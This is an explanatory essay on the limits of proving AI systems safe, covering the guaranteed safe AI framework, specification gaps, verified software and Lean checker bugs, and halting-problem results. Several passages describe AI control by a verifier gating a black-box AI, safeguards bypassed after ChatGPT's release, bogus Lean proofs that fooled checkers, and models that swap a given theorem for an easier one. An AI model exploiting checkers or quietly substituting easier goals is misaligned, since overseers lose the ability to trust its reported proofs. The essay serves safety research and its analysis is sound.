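# Why AI safety is hard to prove for all conditions, and what partial evidence can justify deployment

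## What would a proof of AI safety have to show?

AI safety is research and engineering to keep artificial intelligence systems from acting in harmful or dangerous ways. Much of this work is testing. Before a system is deployed (put to real use, by the public or inside the company that built it), developers run it through standard sets of tasks, have specialists try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), and fix the problems they find. But tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and a widely used system will meet many others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release, despite several months of detailed evaluation.

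A mathematical proof can cover every case without checking each one, which is how we know that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Engineers apply the same idea to computers in formal verification. They write a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, and then prove that the system meets it for every possible input, usually with a machine checking each step. Chip designers do this routinely. Could someone prove an AI system safe in the same way, and what exactly would the theorem be?

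### The four links

A proof of AI safety, as most people would understand it, has to connect four things: what people value, a written specification of those values, the trained system, and the system's effects in the world. People value not being injured, not being lied to, and much else that they would struggle to list, and someone has to turn all of this into the specification. Checking the trained system against it is hard because nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and even the makers cannot tell by reading those numbers whether the system meets the specification. The proof also has to cover effects in the world because a model puts out only text or commands, and any harm comes later, in a hospital or on a power grid, for example.

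Ordinary formal verification covers the middle of this chain, from the specification to the system. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows how little such a proof can guarantee, using the example of a program meant to sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets it. The proof that it does is sound, because an empty list has no items out of order. It is easy to fix the specification by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but somebody has to notice that this requirement is missing.

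### The form of a safety theorem

A theorem about a system's effects comes with a condition attached:

*If the world model W is accurate, then the system S meets the specification φ, in every case or with probability at least 1 − ε.*

The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. It is part of the proof and is separate from any picture of the world an AI may have learned in training. The number ε is the risk of failure that the proof allows, perhaps one in a million.

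For example, suppose a valve must never open while the pressure in a pipe is above 10 bar. The pressure sensor can be off by as much as 0.2 bar, so the engineer writes a controller that opens the valve only at a reading of 9.8 bar or less. The true pressure is then at most 9.8 + 0.2 = 10 bar. This proof covers every reading the sensor could ever give, which no amount of testing could do. But it depends on W, which here contains the claims that the sensor is never off by more than 0.2 bar, that the valve moves only on command, and that the pressure does not jump between the reading and the opening. If the sensor corrodes and its error exceeds 0.2 bar, the guarantee no longer holds, although every step of the proof is still correct.

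This is less of a defect than it seems, because the engineer has replaced a vague worry about the whole apparatus with three specific assumptions, each of which a technician can check at a bench.

The calculation can also include some uncertainty about W. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the world model has at most a small probability δ of being wrong at each of n steps. A system proved safe within the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. (Strictly, δ has to bound the chance of error at each step given that the model has been right so far.) If δ is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand, so even a flawless proof based on a fairly good model guarantees rather little over a long run. The true probability may be much higher, because the model can be wrong without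 anything bad happening.

### Proof and evidence from cases

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) sorts ways of checking a program by how much they cover. Tests cover finitely many inputs. Checks that run while the program is in use cover every real execution, but catch a violation only when it happens. A proof covers all possible inputs.

Evidence from observed cases applies to new cases only if we assume that the new ones resemble the old. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. Even that conclusion is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still drive a million miles without failing more than a third of the time. Conditions also change, sometimes because of the car. For example, human drivers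 may get more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them.

A proof still relies on this kind of evidence. For example, the claim that the sensor is never off by more than 0.2 bar came from measuring sensors. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes formal verification as deductive evidence whose quality depends partly on whether the verified model matches the system as built. People have to check that match by examining the system itself.

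### Meeting the specification and having the right one

Engineers use the word verification for checking that a system meets its specification, and validation for checking that the specification is what people wanted. Lahiri illustrates the difference with a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. Each reading has an exact formal specification, and a programmer could prove a program correct against either, but the proof would not show which one the user meant. According to Lahiri, the user is the only authority on whether the specification is correct.

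Experts miss such errors too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required everything in the output to appear in both lists, but did not require everything in both lists to appear in the output, so an empty list passes here too. Amster and colleagues worked with a set of 182 small cases in which the formal specification did not match the plain-English requirement, and the program passed verification in all 182. The cases were selected for that property, so the result does not measure how often such errors occur, but it shows that a pass from the verifier gives no information about this type of mistake.

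This problem is more pressing now that AI tools write many of these specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal language tend to be well formed but often get the meaning wrong, so verification based on them can give false assurance. Amster and colleagues offer a partial remedy. One AI model translates the specification back into English without access to the original request, and another compares the result with the request. The method's average accuracy on faithful and unfaithful specifications was between 88% and 93%, depending on the formal language. This is useful, but it is again evidence from cases, and it relies on a model's judgement rather than a proof.

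### From a valve to human values

Unlike the valve requirement, a value specification is meant to capture what is good or right instead of one technical property. An example is the requirement that a system act as people would endorse on reflection. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann hopes for specifications close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection". She directs a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI funded by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

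An engineer can justify the valve's 10 bar figure by measuring the strength of the pipe's steel. Even so, the valve's specification is incomplete, because a valve that never opens would satisfy it. For the value specification, someone must first define "people", "endorse" and "reflection" mathematically, and no measurement can show whether those definitions are right.

The step from specification to system is more open to proof. One could train a model to score outcomes the way a thoughtful group of people might, and then try to prove that the system never acts in a way that gets a low score. The resulting theorem would be about the scoring model, however, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in which tracks a concept like harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a capable system is optimising for the stand-in.

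More ambitious specifications also require larger world models. A proof about the valve has to describe only one pipe. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, which is a far more modest requirement than reflective endorsement. Even this proof needs a detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on many kinds of facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but the proof would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

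### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, give the clearest current statement of what a full proof would involve. Their framework, called guaranteed safe AI, requires three components. A *world model* gives the consequences of any output of the AI. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which consequences are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, which anyone can audit, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

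In their formal version, the AI is a policy π, a rule that picks an action given everything observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modellers may be unsure which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, such as the probability that someone is seriously harmed. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range, say below one in a million. The specification should encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few.

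During operation, the verifier checks each output the AI proposes and blocks any it does not approve, so the AI itself can remain a black box. The proposal also includes a monitor that watches for signs that the world model has gone wrong, and a simpler backup system that can take over, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot just switch off on a motorway.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, and they do not require any component to be perfect. The lower grades include much of what developers do today.

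| Component | A low grade | A middle grade | The top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 4: a logical formula with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
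| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The sorting program comes close to the top grade for a world model, although that grade sounds paradoxical. "The output is in order" concerns only inputs and outputs, so the program's surroundings don't matter. Reflective endorsement would need something like grade 7 for the specification.

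The verifier grades don't quite match the definition. The definition accepts an asymptotic guarantee, meaning one that holds in the limit of unlimited computation. But the paper also says that strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or above, where the user knows after any finite run how much remains unchecked. The stricter standard seems right for deployment decisions, since a guarantee that holds only in the limit is compatible with any result after a finite amount of computation.

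*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is the most ambitious proposal for proving AI safe. It argues that proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. The argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof means searching an enormous space of possible proofs, but a program of about 300 lines can check one quickly. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they do not trust. Under the proposal, humans would write the specification with AI assistance. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered generating the code and proving it correct to be the two really hard steps.

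Three years later, those steps look much easier. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records that the agency gave up funding specialised AI for the job because it expected general models to acquire many of the abilities anyway. Ammann now expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. She also considers timely international agreement on using such gates less likely than before. Some critics doubt that a good enough world model is possible at all. Dalrymple has become pessimistic about timing, telling the Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to assume advanced systems are reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*.

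### What a finished proof would leave open

In October 2013, Luke Muehlhauser argued in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* that a proof raises confidence, all else equal, but never to 100%. The formal specification may fail to capture everything people care about, and the proof may contain an error. He wrote the piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

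The worry about errors has shrunk since then. Muehlhauser's example was a digital signature scheme whose designers had missed a mistake in its four-page proof. A small, well-tested checking program is good at catching such mistakes, though some risk remains in the checker and the axioms. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, as MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2005 message that Muehlhauser quotes. A series of predictions about the world, however, becomes less reliable as it gets longer, as the shrinking value of (1 − δ)ⁿ illustrates.

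Faster checking does not fix an omission in the specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write and test software, similarly argues that as people hand over more of the checking to proofs and other mechanical tools, it becomes clearer that the remaining question is whether the specification is right. Muehlhauser expected that question to be much harder for "friendliness", MIRI's word at the time for AI that is good for humanity, than for security or ordinary safety. He wrote that specifying friendliness takes a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at.

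## What have proofs about software and cryptography guaranteed in practice?

Muehlhauser thought security was much easier to specify than friendliness, and proofs about security have a long record. Cryptographers have been proving theorems about ciphers since the 1970s. Programmers have proved the correctness of compilers, an operating-system kernel, and programs that keep data consistent across many computers. Attackers and testers have since found faults in some of these systems, often without contradicting any theorem.

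### Rabin's cipher and the factoring assumption

In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published an encryption system and proved that breaking it is as hard as factoring a large number. The recipient picks two large primes p and q, keeps them secret, and publishes their product n. To encrypt a message, a sender squares it, divides by n, and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows p and q can easily find the square roots of that remainder, one of which is the message.

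The proof turns any method of breaking the cipher into a method of factoring n. Suppose someone can find square roots modulo n without knowing p and q. You pick a random number r, square it, and give them the remainder after dividing by n. They return a root t, but the square usually has four roots, and they can't tell which one you started with. Half the time t is neither r nor −r, and then r − t shares exactly one prime factor with n, which you can calculate quickly. With n = 77 and r = 10, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. The roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If they return 45, the difference is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so 77 = 7 × 11.

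Rabin's theorem is correct, but as Muehlhauser noted for MIRI, it gives security only if factoring is hard, and nobody has proved that. People believe factoring is hard because mathematicians have long searched for a fast method without finding one. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly. If someone builds one, Rabin's cipher will no longer be secure, even though the theorem will still be true.

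Factoring is at least a famous problem, but the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, whose criticisms appear on a University of Waterloo site, complain that many later proofs assume some contrived problem is hard when nobody has studied it carefully. In some cases the problem is just a restatement of breaking the protocol, so the proof is circular.

Koblitz and Menezes also object to proofs in which converting an attack into a solution to the hard problem takes too many extra steps. Suppose the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve, and the proof converts an attack of T steps into a solution of 2⁴⁰ × T steps. The theorem then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which a laptop can do in about an hour. They say designers sometimes recommend key sizes without accounting for the extra steps.

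### Attacks outside the specification

Rabin's theorem covered only attackers who had to find the square roots themselves. Soon after Rabin published his system, Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, pointed out that an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. The attack uses the same calculation as the proof. The attacker squares r, divides by n, and sends the remainder as if it were an ordinary encrypted message. The user, who can take square roots, returns t, and half the time the attacker can then factor n and read everything.

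Cryptographers later adopted definitions of security that account for such chosen-ciphertext attacks. But an attacker may not need a full decryption. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA using only the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure the electricity a computer draws or the radiation it gives off while it decrypts. Security proofs usually leave out these side channels, and Koblitz and Menezes call the existing models of them "woefully inadequate". They add that a proof can even do harm if designers drop a feature because it is unnecessary for the proof, even though it was blocking an attack outside the model.

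The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018 along with the related Meltdown attack, showed that some assumptions about processors were wrong. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) explains Spectre with a two-line program that checks that a number i is within the length of a list and, if so, reads entry i. One could model this program mathematically and prove that it changes only those parts of the cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) that can hold i, the list, or the result.

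On many real processors this is false. To save time, the processor starts reading entry i before the check has finished, and discards the result if i turns out to be too large. By then the read has changed the cache, and another program can detect the change by timing its own reads. An attacker who supplies a suitable i can therefore learn about data that the check was supposed to protect. Murray and van Oorschot note that adding this behaviour to the model makes the proof cover Spectre, but next year's processors may have another feature that the model lacks.

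Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds verified systems, is more optimistic. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, he recommends theorems that cover hardware and software together and include the timing of a program's actions. Such theorems would help a lot with timing attacks, but would do nothing about radiation unless the model also included it.

### Errors in the proof

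Sometimes the proof itself is wrong, as with the signature scheme in Muehlhauser's example. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published new kinds of digital signature, including ordered multisignatures (OMS), which let several parties sign a message in turn and produce one compact signature. They presented OMS as more efficient and more secure than its rivals, with proofs. In 2009 Hwang and colleagues showed that a scheme from this work was easy to break. (Muehlhauser names OMS as the broken scheme, but the attack seems to have been on a companion scheme in the same paper, in which a signer's identity serves as the public key.)

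Koblitz and Menezes say that an "alarming number" of security proofs have turned out to be wrong, including some by prominent researchers. They blame pressure to publish, conference deadlines and rushed peer review. Machine checking removes most of this problem, and most large proofs about software since they wrote have used it.

### What the seL4 theorem covers

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). seL4's developers have proved that the machine code of its ARM and RISC-V versions does what an abstract specification describes and nothing more. They have also proved that no program can change data (integrity) or read data (confidentiality) without permission. Because the proof covers the machine code, users of these versions don't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

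This gives users a guarantee that testing could not. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, they can run a large, untrusted old program beside a critical one. If they have set the system up correctly, the integrity theorem guarantees that the old program cannot interfere with the critical one, so nobody has to verify or even read the old program. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly leave the AI a black box and rely on a verifier around it for the proof.

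seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The ARM version contains about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code that the developers assume to be correct, and the proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The hardware has to work as the model predicts. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel, so someone has to verify their drivers separately. The confidentiality theorem covers only the channels in the model, and the developers say openly that others exist, timing among them.

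Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, told a general audience in 2009 that it took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", leaving people to examine the rest. This greatly reduces what people have to check by hand, but they can easily mistake it for a broader guarantee. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free". Even experts have to work to understand what the proof covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

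### Where the bugs were in verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when messages go missing or arrive twice. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement, but none of the 16 bugs the researchers found were in the protocols.

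| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system and network | 11 | A server deleted its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
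| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The build tool stopped reading the prover's output at a line reporting zero errors, so it missed the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. When this happened, any program would pass, including one that asserted something false.

The specification bug in the table was more debatable. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable its protection against repeated requests, and it still passed verification. The developers replied that, as they understood the consistency property, it did not include this protection, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Both sides accepted the proof but disagreed about what users were entitled to expect from it.

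Even code generated from a proof could crash. In one system, whose proof did not cover memory use, a function automatically translated from verified code ran out of memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of those bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. Since only about 2% of the sampled bugs were in the protocols, finding none among the 16 bugs in the verified systems would be unsurprising even if proofs did nothing. Better evidence that the proofs helped is that the team spent months searching the verified protocols specifically and found no bugs.

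The result also makes sense, because a verified part can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or the verifier hides it. The shim layer is not verified, so a single mistake there is enough to cause a violation.

### Can anyone prove a program correct?

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that trying to prove programs correct was misconceived. They said mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read it, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, which exposes errors. They argued that nobody would do this for a program's correctness proof, because it is long, dull and concerns only that program. They also observed that such proofs involve far more assumptions than proofs in pure mathematics.

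The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a complete proof of a running program's behaviour is impossible in principle, however good the tools become. He reasoned that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and no deduction from axioms can establish what a physical process will do.

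Murray and van Oorschot define a proof as an argument about a formal model of a system. They treat the claim that the real system is secure as empirical, so it also needs observation. They give the example of row-hammer attacks, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that the contents of neighbouring cells change. If a proof's model lets a cell change only when something writes to it, such an attack doesn't refute the proof, but it shows that the model is wrong about the machine. Engineers similarly use mathematics on models of bridges without claiming to have proved anything about the bridges themselves.

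As with the valve, the proof leaves people with a list of assumptions to check, but Chlipala points out that some of these can be eliminated. Suppose one team proves a program correct using a description of the processor's instructions, and another team proves that the processor matches the description. The combined theorem is only about the machine's inputs and outputs. If the description has a mistake that matters, one of the two proofs will fail.

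The argument is sound, but Fetzer's objection still applies to the bottom layer, where someone has to check that the physical chip behaves like its model. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that few people would read the proofs, but they underestimated how much of the checking machines could do.

### Long proofs and the programs that check them

The longer a proof is, the more likely it is that people checking it will miss an error. If each of 30,000 lemmas has an independent one in 10,000 chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all of them are right is only about 5%. Yudkowsky's point was that machine-checked proofs don't accumulate independent chances of error in this way. The remaining risk is a flaw in the checker, which could affect any proof it has checked.

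In 2026 people found several such flaws in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a bug in the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks every proof. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it three days later. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

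A second, independently written checker is a safeguard, but it can fail on the same proof as the first. One such checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and the release notes of Lean (2026) record that Kumar had also found a way to exploit both bugs within a single proof. In September the developers fixed three more kernel flaws, which they had found through adversarial AI testing, according to the notes for Lean (2026) version 4.34.0. Lean's notes also describe a bogus proof that got past both the kernel and nanoda.

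A proof checker can accept a false proof even if its kernel has no flaw. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that used a Lean function for cutting a piece out of a text. When asked for a piece starting extremely far beyond the end, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. This let Lean prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The proof relied on an option that tells Lean to trust its compiler. That option appears as an extra axiom if the user asks for the list of axioms, but the tick marks alone don't reveal it.

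An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger one of these flaws, but an AI system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find one. Tegmark and Omohundro have this situation in mind when they propose accepting proofs from an AI that people do not trust. The proposal still looks reasonable, but it needs more than one checker and people who keep trying to break them.

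### What AI has changed

Until recently the main obstacle was labour. The seL4 team estimated that its original proof took about 20 person-years. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* also says that verification never spread because proofs require so much time and expertise, and predicts that AI will remove this obstacle. Galois is a verification company and has an interest in making that prediction, but the mathematical results of 2026 support it.

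Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long, and an earlier version had a gap that took about a year to repair. Mathematicians expected translating the proof into a form a computer could check would take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running its model Claude completed the translation in 11 days in August 2026, in 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

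Axiom Math, a start-up, has since formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company had not been sure this would work, because the theorems and definitions build on one another and the agents had to keep every connection intact.

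The agents' work on Fermat's Last Theorem matters for safety proofs because it shows how a proof can be reliable even when the agents writing it make mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, and some were false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Such mistakes slowed the work but could not corrupt the result, because a sound checker will not accept a proof of a false lemma and the final theorem needs all its lemmas proved.

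Only the top-level statement had to be right from the start. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because mathematicians have agreed on its statement for centuries. A program also confirmed that the agents' version matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. This check is useful because, as Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, models sometimes replace the statement they were given with an easier one and prove that.

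Software rarely comes with such a statement. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system for cryptographic code in real use. AI writes the proofs, but the theorems come from existing libraries of formal specifications, which most other software lacks. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) had AI write the specifications too. His system produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot, so theorems that nobody carefully chose can still be useful.

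Chlipala argues that a buffer overflow, a common flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, gives an attacker so much control that hardly any theorem about the program would remain true. For a route-finding program, proving that it returns the shortest path, or merely a path, or merely a list of places on the map, would rule out the overflow. So proving a specification can prevent much of the damage even when the specification falls well short of what users want.

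Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a program for compressing files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that never compressed anything would also satisfy this theorem, but the agents proved others about the compression format. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent tested lean-zip on more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on and which the proofs assume to be correct.

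It also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip if the file's stated uncompressed size was several exabytes. Nothing had been proved about the code that reads this stated size. Faster proving would not have prevented the crash, because nobody had written down that the program should compare the stated size with the size of the file itself.

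## Can any procedure certify every safe program?

A theorem that Alan Turing published in 1936 rules out a universal checker that certifies every safe program and no unsafe ones. This holds even if the specification has no gaps like the one in lean-zip's, AI can write proofs with almost no effort, and "safe" only means never performing one particular action. Several papers have concluded from this that nobody can verify or contain advanced AI, but the theorem does not imply that.

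### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run forever. Suppose a program D takes any program's code and an input, and always determines correctly whether that program halts on that input. We can then write a program G that takes a program's code and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G loops forever if D outputs "halts", and stops if D outputs "runs forever".

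When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if D outputs "halts" and halts if D outputs "runs forever." D is wrong either way, so no such D can exist.

You can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but no method can confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. If such a method existed, you could run the two methods side by side on any program, and one of them would eventually give the answer, so together they would do the job of D.

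This limit applies to every kind of evidence that a machine can check. If every program that never halts had a certificate (a finite piece of evidence, such as a proof, that a machine can check in finite time), you could confirm that any such program never halts by trying all possible certificates until one passed. No method can do this for every such program, so some non-halting programs have no certificate under any system you choose.

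### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the halting problem to safety. For any program M and input w, one can write a new program that simulates M on w and does something harmful if the simulation finishes. The simulation affects nothing outside the computer, so the new program is safe exactly when M never halts on w. A procedure that certified every safe program and no unsafe one would therefore correctly identify every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

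The same argument applies to properties other than harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can decide any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof takes a program q that has the property and assumes that a program which runs forever in silence lacks it. A new program simulates M on w and then behaves like q, so it has the property exactly when M halts on w. If the silent program has the property, the proof uses a q that lacks it, and the new program has the property exactly when M does not halt on w. The theorem does not cover properties of the code's text, such as whether it contains a delete instruction, and these are often easy to check.

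A program's safety can also depend on whether a mathematical conjecture is true. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as in 8 = 3 + 5. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not such a sum. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle treats the conjecture as open, with no counterexample known below 4 × 10¹⁸.

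Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and it did not misbehave. A similar program based on the false claim that every square is below a million misbehaved at step 1,001. If someone proves Goldbach's conjecture, the proof will certify the first program, but by the theorem, any certification method will still miss infinitely many other safe programs.

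### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run, and asks separately whether evidence can confirm that a program breaks a rule and whether it can confirm that a program follows it. The answers depend on the rule. In the table, B(p, t) means that program p has taken the forbidden action within t steps, Out(p, h) is everything p ever publishes when a secret bit is h, and A(p, n, t) means that p has answered request n within t steps.

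| Rule | When program p complies | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | B(p, t) is false for every t | Yes | No |
| Publish the same thing whatever the secret | Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1) | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | For every n there is a t with A(p, n, t) | No | No |

The first row follows from the argument about harm. For the other two, Pérez-Acle uses two programs that link the rule to the halting problem. The first publishes the secret only after M halts, so it keeps the secret exactly when M never halts. The second publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but waits for M to halt before publishing a 0 if the secret is 1. It breaks the rule exactly when M never halts, because only then does the report stay empty for a secret of 1.

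The second case depends on ignoring the timing of the reports. If a difference in timing counted as a leak, a watcher could confirm every leak by running both versions until they differed.

Similarly, a program can handle request n by simulating M for n steps and answering only if M has not halted. It answers every request exactly when M never halts. Another program answers requests only after M halts, so it breaks the rule exactly when M never halts.

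A general test underlies these results. Evidence can confirm that a program complies with a rule about visible behaviour exactly when a finite record of what the program has done establishes compliance, whatever it does later, and a machine can list all such records. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" passes this test. A rule that the program never does something fails because the next step may break it, and "answers every request" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

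Pérez-Acle therefore recommends writing requirements in terms of something the program visibly does. Such a rule must count a program that does nothing as a violation. The program may still act later, so no finite record could show that it complies. But people mostly want safety rules to ensure that certain things never happen, and a program that does nothing satisfies that.

### A safe program that the rules miss

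Pérez-Acle shows how to write, for any certification method that never certifies an unsafe program, a safe program that the method misses. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the method would have certified an unsafe program, which it never does. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe. The program is only a constant number of bits longer than the method's checker. In Pérez-Acle's implementation, the addition was less than a thousand characters.

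The same construction gives a version of Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements unproved. Here the certificates are proofs in a formal system F. The program searches F for a proof of its own safety and acts unsafely exactly when it finds one. If F proves only true statements about programs, then this program is safe, but F cannot prove it.

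We just proved this program safe, however, by assuming that F proves only true statements. Adding that assumption to F as a new axiom gives a stronger system that can prove the program safe. The stronger system will have an unprovable safe program of its own, but that program can be proved safe in another system. By Gödel's theorem, no single system proves every true statement, but an engineer verifying one program needs only a system that can prove that program safe.

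Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. By their definitions, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it is an AGI if it can solve, with some non-zero probability, every problem that a human can provably solve. Their proof uses the gap between what a system can prove and what we can prove about it.

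In the simplest version, someone writes a program that queries the AI about whether that same program always halts. If the AI answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts. A safe AI cannot answer yes, because that would make the answer false. A human who assumes that the AI is safe can therefore prove that the program halts, but the AI itself must decline to answer.

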